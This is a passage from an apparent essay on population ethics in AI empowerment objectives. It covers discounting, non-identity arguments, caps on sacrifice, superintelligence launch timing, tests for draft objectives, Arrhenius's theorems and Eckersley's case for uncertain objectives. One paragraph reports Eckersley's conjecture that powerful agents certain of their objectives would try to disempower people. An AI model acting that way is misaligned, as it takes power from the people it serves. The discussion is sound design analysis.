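The corollary also protects only the last bit. A fall from 4 bits to 1 is outside its scope, even within one generation.

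### Discounting

A designer could instead protect present people by discounting the future more steeply. If a generation lasts 30 years, a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.35% a year, while a rate of 3% a year gives a γ of about 0.4. At that higher rate, the largest present sacrifice that an endless series of gains can justify falls from all 4 bits to about 1.6 with the formula and 1.3 with the sum of bits. With only one later generation, the two rules give different answers to the original choice, because the formula requires a γ above 1/3 and the sum of bits requires one above 1/2.

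This works only because it reduces the importance of later people in every decision. With γ = 0.4, people born five generations from now have about 1% of the weight of people alive today. This setting would protect present people from extreme demands, but it would also let them make small gains that impose enormous losses on people 150 years from now. Broome's objection that a benefit does not matter less just because it comes later applies fully here. It seems better to choose γ for reasons that concern time itself, if there are any, and to limit sacrifice with a separate rule.

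### Uncertainty about distant effects

One good reason to give distant gains less weight is that they may never happen. Suppose Save gives the next generation 4 bits with probability p and otherwise leaves it with 2. Under the formula, the one-bit loss to present people is justified only if p is at least 37%. Under the sum of bits, p must be at least 56%.

With many later generations, even a modest chance that the gain disappears makes a large difference to how much present people sacrifice. If the gain has an 8% chance per generation of vanishing for good, leaving later people with 2 bits each, the formula with ξ = 1 no longer justifies completely disempowering present people. If the chance is 50% per generation, the sacrifice falls to about 1.8 bits. These figures assume ρ = 1, and a higher ρ would lower the sacrifice further because it penalizes uncertain outcomes.

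Christian Tarsney has examined the more general worry that the long-run effects of our actions may be too unpredictable to guide what we do. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), however, argues that this century could fix values, institutions and the distribution of power for an extremely long time, especially through the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If that is right, gains from better institutions might hardly fade. How long gains last probably varies from case to case, since a constitutional rule that an AI system enforces may last for centuries, while a stock of resources can run out in less than one.

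The probabilities would also come from the system's own model of the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could make such a model convenient but inaccurate and lead to wishful thinking. People can observe their own loss of power immediately, but nobody alive now can check whether the promised gain to people in 200 years arrives. If an objective accepts large sacrifices for distant gains, a forecasting error can do great damage before anyone discovers it.

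### Whether present people owe the sacrifice

The figures so far show how much present people can lose before each ranking stops placing Save above Spend. But we do not always have a duty to bring about the better outcome, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to distinguish what is better from what is required. Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's 2019 working paper, *Staking our future*, sets out the argument. Mogensen is responding to the strong longtermism of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who hold that effects on the far future matter most to how good our options are, and that we are morally required to bring about the better far future. Part of their case concerns raising average wellbeing in a future population of roughly fixed size, which is similar to the choice between Spend and Save. Mogensen argues that even if such improvements have enormous value,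 we are not required to make them, because they make nobody in particular better off.

The supporting example is a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she chooses. If her only options are to have a mildly happy child or no child, either seems permissible. The same is true if her only options are a gloriously happy child or no child. Now suppose that all three options are open. If she is permitted to have no child instead of the gloriously happy one, and the mildly happy child instead of none, it is hard to see why she may not have the mildly happy child. If people kept making this choice, the future would be mildly happy and nobody would have done anything wrong.

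Mogensen does not deny that the gloriously happy child would be better, or even that Hiroko has a moral reason to choose that child. Like Pummer, he distinguishes a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. A very good future has great justifying power, perhaps enough to excuse us from some duties to people alive now, but it has no requiring power if it is better for nobody in particular. Someone who declines to work for the far future must still fulfil those duties, since they lack that excuse for neglecting them.

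The weak point is the step from judging pairs of options to judging all three. Parfit's case of rescuing one stranger or two has the same structure, but the step fails there because it is wrong to take the risk and then save only one. Mogensen can reply that the second stranger is a real person who dies. Parfit's Clare is a harder case for him, because the child who would live to 80 never exists if she does not wait. People who think Clare acts wrongly therefore have a reason to reject the verdict on Hiroko. Those who share that verdict may instead start to doubt their judgement of Clare, though Clare's first child dies young and Hiroko's is only less happy.

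For an empowerment objective, the argument makes the present sacrifice a range instead of a single figure. In the case with one later generation, present people would be permitted to lose up to about 1.8 bits for the sake of later people, but would not be required to lose anything. An objective function has no natural way to represent this, because it ranks Save either above or below Spend. A designer could have the system explain both plans and let people choose. That would respect the permission, but the choice would again lie with people who gain from Spend.

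Unruh (2019), in *Can we benefit in non-identity cases?*, supports the opposite intuition with a case called Beneficial Policy. A community can adopt a policy that would make the standard of living a tiny bit lower over the next few centuries and then benefit people in the further future. The community declines, and the people who later live without those benefits would not have existed under the policy, so refusing it deprived them of nothing. Unruh still thinks the community should have adopted the policy, and that the natural explanation is that doing so would have benefited future people.

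Suppose the policy lowers every person in the first ten generations from 4 bits to 3.99, and then gives every person in later generations 5 bits instead of 4. With four people in each generation, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the discounted loss under the formula is about 0.011 and the discounted gain is about 0.44. The policy would pass under the formula with a loss of up to 0.34 bits per person in the first ten generations, and under the sum of bits with a loss of up to 0.54. Under the narrow term, it fails even with a loss of 0.01 bits.

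Unruh argues more broadly that an account of harm cannot be the whole solution. A minimum level of 3 bits, for example, would not favour the policy, since everyone is above that level with or without it. Unruh also describes an 18-year-old who could give her child an adequate start in life now or a different child a much better start later. Nobody would fall below any plausible standard, yet she seems to have at least a good reason to wait.

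Unruh and Mogensen may disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that there is a reason to benefit later people, and Unruh sometimes claims only that there is a moral reason, "if not an obligation", to do so. They differ over whether that reason can require anything when the sacrifice is very small. I don't expect more examples to settle this, but a designer can act on their agreement by having a system at least choose the plan that is better for later people whenever present people lose nothing by it.

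### Caps on sacrifice

The demandingness objection, that a moral theory requires too much of us, usually concerns what people should give up by their own choice. An AI system would take power from people whether or not they agreed, so the case for a limit is stronger. One simple limit rules out any plan under which someone alive now loses more than a fixed number of bits for the sake of later people. The system then ranks the remaining plans impersonally. A limit of 1 bit still allows the system to choose Save, but a limit of 0.9 bits does not, and later people then have 2 bits each instead of 4.

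The cap has to apply to each person, not to the average. It also needs a minimum level, because losing one bit leaves someone who could choose between only two outcomes with no choice.

A cap that resets each generation gives little protection against mistaken forecasts. If a system keeps forecasting gains that never arrive, it can take one bit from each generation, and after four generations a population that started with 4 bits has none. Measuring the loss from a stored level prevents this. Heitzig and Potham's permissibility rule already acts as a very strict cap. In its two-generation form, with a starting level of 4 bits, the rule permits Save only if present people lose nothing.

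Giving present people extra weight is a gentler alternative to a cap, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on their losses. When every later generation gains, complete disempowerment of present people is acceptable under the sum of bits unless their losses count more than 4.5 times as much as later people's gains. Under the formula with ξ = 1, the weight must exceed 1.8. Both thresholds rise if later generations are larger, while a cap stays fixed.

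### The timing of advanced AI

Waiting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may make it safer for everyone who comes later, but requires a large sacrifice from people alive now, many of whom will die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out the best timing for people who already exist and leaves out later generations.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, launching raises existing people's life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is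 below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as medium, the limit would be about 44%.

An empowerment objective with a narrow term could reach a similar conclusion even if superintelligence took away most of people's power. Suppose the system adds up each existing person's bits over every year of life, and successful superintelligence would reduce each person from 4 bits to 1. Each person would have 160 bit-years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so the system would accept a risk of up to 89%. It would value a very long life with a single binary choice more than an ordinary life with 16 possible outcomes.

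Bostrom's later models allow waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the basic version implies that existing people do best if the launch happens once the risk is down to about 19%. Starting from 20%, they would wait about eight months. More elaborate versions add discounting, risk aversion and faster safety progress once a deployable system exists. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the timeline further, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

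In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) instead considered which gamble would be rational for humanity. As Bostrom summarizes the model, the best moment to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk of catastrophe from other sources. The harm of a year's delay is then a small chance of disaster for humanity, whereas Bostrom's model counts the deaths of the 2.5% of people who would die that year.

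The difference is large. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk again starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Under Binder's condition, the launch would then come after 29 years, at a risk of about 0.9%. At Bostrom's death rate, slightly more than half of the people alive at the start would have died by then. If the background risk were 1% a year, the launch would come after about eight years, at a risk of about 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and thought selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

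In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to leaving out later generations and doubts that Bostrom can avoid responsibility for his result by saying it holds only from one perspective. He adds that existing people care about those who come after them, and that few would accept anything like a 95% risk of death for a chance to live to 1,000. This second objection applies even if only present people count, because it concerns what they want. Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

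Bostrom is open about the restriction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The foreword to an online version says that an impersonal analysis was part of the original plan. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicts that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply defends the person-affecting stance as one possible component of a more complex view. That seems a fair defence of the research, but a system that used only this component to decide when to launch would give no weight to future people whom a disaster would prevent from existing.

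But counting later people does not always favour delay. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists changing the timing of AGI among the ways to give humanity more time to deliberate before it makes irreversible decisions. But it also describes a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0% while making civilization 5% less valuable at all later times, partly through authoritarian control. Expected value would fall from 99% of its full level to 95%. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause could require a similar apparatus, or that a temporary pause could become permanent. Either would harm later people as well as those who die waiting.

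## Testing a draft objective and acting when the formulations disagree

A draft objective may reach a reviewer as a reward function, a constraint or a few paragraphs of instructions, and its author may never have thought about who will be born. The reviewer can find out what it implies for later generations by feeding it small invented futures, changing one feature at a time and watching the score. For a constraint, the reviewer watches which plans it permits. Five changes bring out most of the choices that matter:

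1. Replace the later people with equally many others who have the same power.
2. Add one person with the average amount of power.
3. Remove everyone.
4. Offer three options whose populations overlap.
5. Repeat a small gain over many generations.

### Replacing people

Replacing the later people with others should not change the score, unless the designer wants a narrow objective. This test works best in a comparison of two plans, because a narrow term does not score a single plan on its own. For example, the narrow term put Save ahead by 2 bits when three of Spend's later people would also be born under Save. If three strangers with 4 bits replace them under Save, Spend is ahead by 4 bits.

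If a draft isn't meant to be narrow, a change like this usually comes from a baseline rule that counts missing people as having lost out, or a world model whose states name particular individuals.

A draft can also pass because it ignores later people. The reviewer should reduce every later person's empowerment by one bit and check that the draft's score falls. If it doesn't, the roster probably contains only people who were alive when the system started.

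### Adding one person

Everyone has 3 bits under Grow, so a thirteenth later person with 3 bits leaves the average unchanged. There is no agreed right answer to this test. What the reviewer wants to know is the price that the draft puts on a birth, meaning the most power the system would take from one person alive now, who has 3 bits, to bring the birth about or to prevent it. With γ = 0.9 and the other parameters at 1, the prices are:

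| Draft | Price of the birth |
|---|---|
| Original formula, whoever is alive | 0.93 bits to prevent it |
| Original formula, every possible person | 2.87 bits to bring it about |
| Critical level of 2 bits | 0.93 bits to bring it about |
| Critical level of 3 bits | 0 |
| Sum of bits | 2.7 bits to bring it about |
| Average bits | 0 |

The draft fails the test if it gives a result that the designer did not expect or cannot defend. Such a result comes from the value that the draft gives to someone who doesn't exist. Axiom P4 sets this value in the first row, and the score of 0 bits for unborn people sets it in the second. A result of zero also needs checking. The critical level of 3 gives zero only because the newcomer has exactly 3 bits, so the reviewer should repeat the test with 2 and 4 bits.

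### Removing everyone

The reviewer should test the draft objective twice, first with the later generation deleted and then with the people alive now deleted instead. The draft fails if an empty world gets the best score, or if a constraint permits an empty world and the system's remaining goal is best met by one. Possible causes of failure are axioms P4 and T4, an average, a rule that minimizes losses, and a minimum level for each person.

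Software can be another cause. Because the P of an empty generation is infinite, a programmer might add one billionth to the sum to stop the program from crashing. This fix also puts a value on extinction, since an empty generation then has a P of about 30 bits, the same as a single person who can choose among a billion outcomes.

### Overlapping populations

The fourth test reuses options X, Y and Z, which the narrow term ranked in a circle. The reviewer compares them in pairs and then all together. A circular ranking suggests that the term counts only people who exist in both outcomes, or that it reassigns extra weight to them in each comparison. A moving baseline can also cause a circle. If the system measures each change against its current plan, every step around the circle looks like a gain.

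The reviewer should also add an empty future to a choice between two populated ones. The draft fails if the system rejects the empty future but switches its preference between the populated ones. A draft that gives each outcome one fixed number passes both parts of the test automatically.

### Repeating a small gain

Suppose each generation has four people with 3 bits each, and a loss to the people alive now would give everyone in every later generation an extra 0.1 bits. With γ = 0.9, Heitzig and Potham's formula permits a loss of up to 0.68 bits for each person alive now. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 2.93 bits, which leaves them almost no choice, and a sum of bits would permit them to lose all 3. The draft fails if the permitted loss keeps growing as the reviewer adds generations or raises γ, which usually happens because nobody capped the loss.

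The test should also be run in reverse, with each generation gaining a tenth of a bit by permanently lowering the starting level of all later generations by the same amount. After 30 such steps, people start with no choice. Every step passes under a narrow term if nobody in the later generations would exist either way. Every step also passes under the formula, applied one step at a time, if γ is below about 0.48. A designer who discounts steeply to fix the first failure is therefore likely to run into this one.

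### Why no draft passes every test

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can meet certain sets of reasonable demands. One of the simplest, as *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* presents it, has four conditions. With power in place of welfare, they are:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same, very high level of power is at least as good as any population in which everyone has very little.
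- Inequality aversion: for any group with a lot of power, there is a larger group with little power such that giving everyone in both groups the same level, somewhere between the two, would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are equally large, and everyone in the first has the same level of power, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance addition: raising the power of everyone who exists and adding people who have some power does not make a population worse.

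To see the conflict, suppose that a million people with 10 bits each are the population that satisfies the quality condition. Raising them to 10.1 bits and adding a vast number of people with 0.1 bits each is at least as good, by dominance addition. If the added group is large enough, giving everyone 0.2 bits instead is at least as good again, by inequality aversion. Raising everyone to 0.3 bits is better still, by egalitarian dominance. The vast population with 0.3 bits each is therefore better than the million with 10 bits each, which the quality condition rules out.

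Each draft violates at least one of the four conditions. A sum of bits and the roster of every possible person both violate quality. The original formula, the average, rank weights and a critical level of 2 bits all violate dominance addition, because under each of them adding people with a little power can make things worse. The narrow term violates egalitarian dominance, because it treats outcomes as equally good when the people with more power are different people. According to a table in *Reconstructing Arrhenius*, all six of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems use egalitarian dominance. A narrow draft therefore avoids all six, but only by rejecting the judgement that gives rise to the non-identity problem.

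Some philosophers would drop the quality condition and accept the repugnant conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) makes this harder with a theorem that uses five weaker conditions. One of them rules out a worse result, in which a population of people in terrible suffering and enough people with lives barely worth living is better than one where everyone has an excellent life. Two of the conditions mention lives with welfare below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to bits alone, only once the designer adds a measure of welfare.

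Arrhenius also assumes that only finitely many levels of welfare lie between any two, at least in some suitably fine-grained set of lives. Someone could reject this and hold that no number of small benefits adds up to a large one. That view is hard to defend when levels are measured in bits, since 99 steps of 0.1 bits lead from 10 bits down to 0.1. It would also be dangerous in practice, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of leading to a very good future, and a system that gave absolute priority to high levels would decide by those chances alone.

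Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X* argues against the theorem in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) and notes that, if that theorem can be rejected, we can still hope to find Parfit's Theory X. The short argument about the million people matters more to a designer than this dispute, because anyone can check which of its steps is false under a draft objective.

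### Eckersley's case against a single complete ranking

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems*, Peter Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Any such ranking violates a condition many people hold strongly. Since there is no political agreement about which condition to give up, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for a developer to choose one.

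Learning the ranking from people doesn't solve this, because their answers to pairwise questions will contain the same conflict. Eckersley adds that methods such as assistance games may already favour a person-affecting view, since they pool the preferences of people who exist.

He proposes that the objective should express uncertainty, and he proves two lower limits on that uncertainty. The first applies to rankings that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The argument about the million people has four comparisons in a circle, and at least two must be left unranked, because any three together imply an answer to the fourth. The second limit applies to systems that give a probability to each comparison. In a circle of n comparisons, the system must have at least a 1/n chance of violating at least one of the conditions, which is 25% in this example.

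Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. For later generations, uncertainty helps only if the candidate objectives differ about what would be bad for them. The original formula, the average and the rule that minimizes losses all favour End, so a system uncertain which of these three is right would still be certain that nobody should be born.

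### Weighting the formulations by credence

A designer who is unsure which formulation is right can give each one a credence, the probability that it is correct, and then add up each option's scores, weighted by these credences. The scores must be on a common scale, and the choice of scale can matter more than the credences.

If the designer has 96% credence in a critical level of 3 bits, which favours End, and 4% in a critical level of 0, which favours Grow, the weighted score favours Grow. The four options score between 3.75 and 12.95 with a critical level of 0, but only between −0.2 and 0.25 with a level of 3, so the level of 0 outweighs the level of 3 even at 4% credence.

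The designer could rescale both so that each gives its best option 1 and its worst option 0. End then wins at a credence of 4%, and Grow wins only above 43%. But this scale depends on which options are available, so adding one terrible plan can change the choice among the others. A narrow term is even harder to include, because it doesn't score outcomes individually.

Eckersley finds the same difficulty in more elaborate methods, such as an imaginary parliament in which ethical theories vote. He points out that an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing that seems sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population.

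### Leaving some options unranked

A partial ranking puts one option above another only if every formulation on the designer's list agrees. It needs no common scale, but the result depends heavily on the list. If the list includes the narrow term, the objective can't rank Spend against Save, which is the simplest non-identity case. Without the narrow term, the range of critical levels from 2 to 3 bits settles that choice, but not the choice between Save, Grow and End.

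The system then needs another way to choose. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking people, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the unranked options as equal and doing research to break the tie, and he considers none of them ideal.

A system that treats unranked options as equal, for example, can end up with a plan that it ranks below the one it started with. It might plan Save, switch to End, and then switch to a version of Save that leaves each person alive now with 2.9 bits instead of 3. Each switch is between unranked options, but the last plan is worse than the first. To prevent this, the system must remember the plans it has turned down and never choose anything that ranks below one of them.

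If the designer has probabilities, Eckersley also suggests taking the option most likely to be best, provided it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Suppose every critical level between 2 and 3 bits is equally likely. Grow then has about a 68% chance of being best, Save 24% and End 8%. The system chooses Grow if the required margin is 30 percentage points, but asks for supervision if it is 50. The rule takes no account of Save ranking first or second at every level in the range, which seems a serious drawback when the other two options differ so much.

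### Choosing softly

Heitzig and Potham's objective is a complete ranking of the kind Eckersley warns against, but their system only tends towards the higher-ranked options. They avoid full maximization because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which maximizing could drive to bad levels, and because the system's model of the world may be wrong about what an action does.

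These are good reasons for caution about small errors, but soft maximization still relies on a single score, so faults in that score still affect its choices. When the objective counts whoever is alive, lowering β from 5 to 1 only reduces the chance of End from 99.5% to about 59%, and it raises the chance of Spend to about 13%. Random choice is also a poor way to handle irreversible decisions that come up repeatedly. A 1% chance of choosing End at each of 100 independent decisions gives a 63% chance of choosing it at least once.

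### Leaving the number of births to people

The designer could instead forbid the system from choosing a plan because it leads to more or fewer people, and leave such decisions to parents and public institutions. This fits Broome's suggestion that we may be entitled to ignore the value of population changes when we decide what to do. It also limits the objective to the cases it handles best. If people's own choices lead to a later generation of four, the system only has to compare Spend with Save, and an impersonal ranking favours Save. If they lead to a generation of twelve, the system tries to give those twelve as much power as it can.

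But a system that does not aim to change the number of births still changes it. Suppose there are enough resources for 1,024 outcomes, divided equally among the next generation. A housing plan makes homes scarcer, and as a side effect this generation has 32 members instead of 64. Each member then has 32 outcomes instead of 16, or 5 bits of power instead of 4. An objective that measures only power per person therefore scores the plan higher because fewer people are born.

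The designer could remove this reward by scoring every plan using the population size that public forecasts gave before the system acted. The calculation would then use 64 people for every plan, so the housing plan would gain nothing. But the score would no longer reflect real crowding. If a plan led to 128 births, each person would have 3 bits, but the score would still be based on 4.

The objective could also limit how much the system may change the number of births, say to 2% in either direction, but this can lead the system to steer births. If the system helps develop an infertility treatment that would raise births by 5%, a strict limit either forbids the treatment or gives the system a reason to discourage other couples from having children.

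It seems better to judge a change in births by how it comes about. Having a child and not having one are both among a parent's options, so a rule could accept changes that result from parents having more options and reject those that result from their having fewer. This rule would accept the infertility treatment and reject the housing plan. It should be a constraint, because the formula gives little weight to the loss of one outcome out of 16.

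Small effects that pass the rule can still add up. A plan that raises births by 1% per generation doubles the population after about 70 generations, without anyone deciding that it should. The objective should therefore set a threshold above which the system must report a forecast change and let a public institution decide. People alive now will run that institution, and they gain from Spend, so it should have authority over the number of births but not over the minimum power later people must have.

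### What surveys can settle

Institutions that decide about population size would benefit from knowing what the public thinks. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Two of them tested Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. In the first, 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The two effects were about equally strong, so participants showed neither neutrality nor the procreation asymmetry.

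The second experiment, with 369 participants, found the same pattern for an empty world and for one with 10 billion people. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarize, nearly 75% of respondents thought a child's future happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision about having another child, while only 15% thought suffering alone was relevant.

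Judgements about whole populations were less symmetrical. Even when told that happiness and suffering were equally intense, 278 participants wanted about 62% of the people in a world to be happy before they considered it better for that world to exist than not, though the most common answer was 51%.

In another experiment, 789 participants chose between two civilizations, one ten times as large as the other, whose members were all equally happy or all equally unhappy. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages. For happy civilizations, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (an average rating of 5.12, where 4 meant no preference), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). No fixed critical level can reproduce this pattern, because it would give each additional person with the same life the same value, however many others there are. In further experiments,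 participants valued both total and average happiness, and preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total.

The wording of the question also matters. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another result from Caviola and colleagues, in which people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. That question was about what people would do as well as which world is better.

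Reinstein summarizes two commissioned reviews of the nine experiments in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* and calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up. One of the reviewers, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the finding about neutrality because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose from.

Surveys like these can test claims about what most people believe. If a designer justifies neutrality about births by saying that everyone shares the intuition, the results are evidence against that claim. But the questions were about happiness, so the answers don't give a critical level in bits, and the participants were Americans recruited online. A survey also can't show that a consistent ranking fits people's answers. If respondents accept all the conditions in one of Arrhenius's theorems, no ranking can satisfy them all, however large the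 sample.
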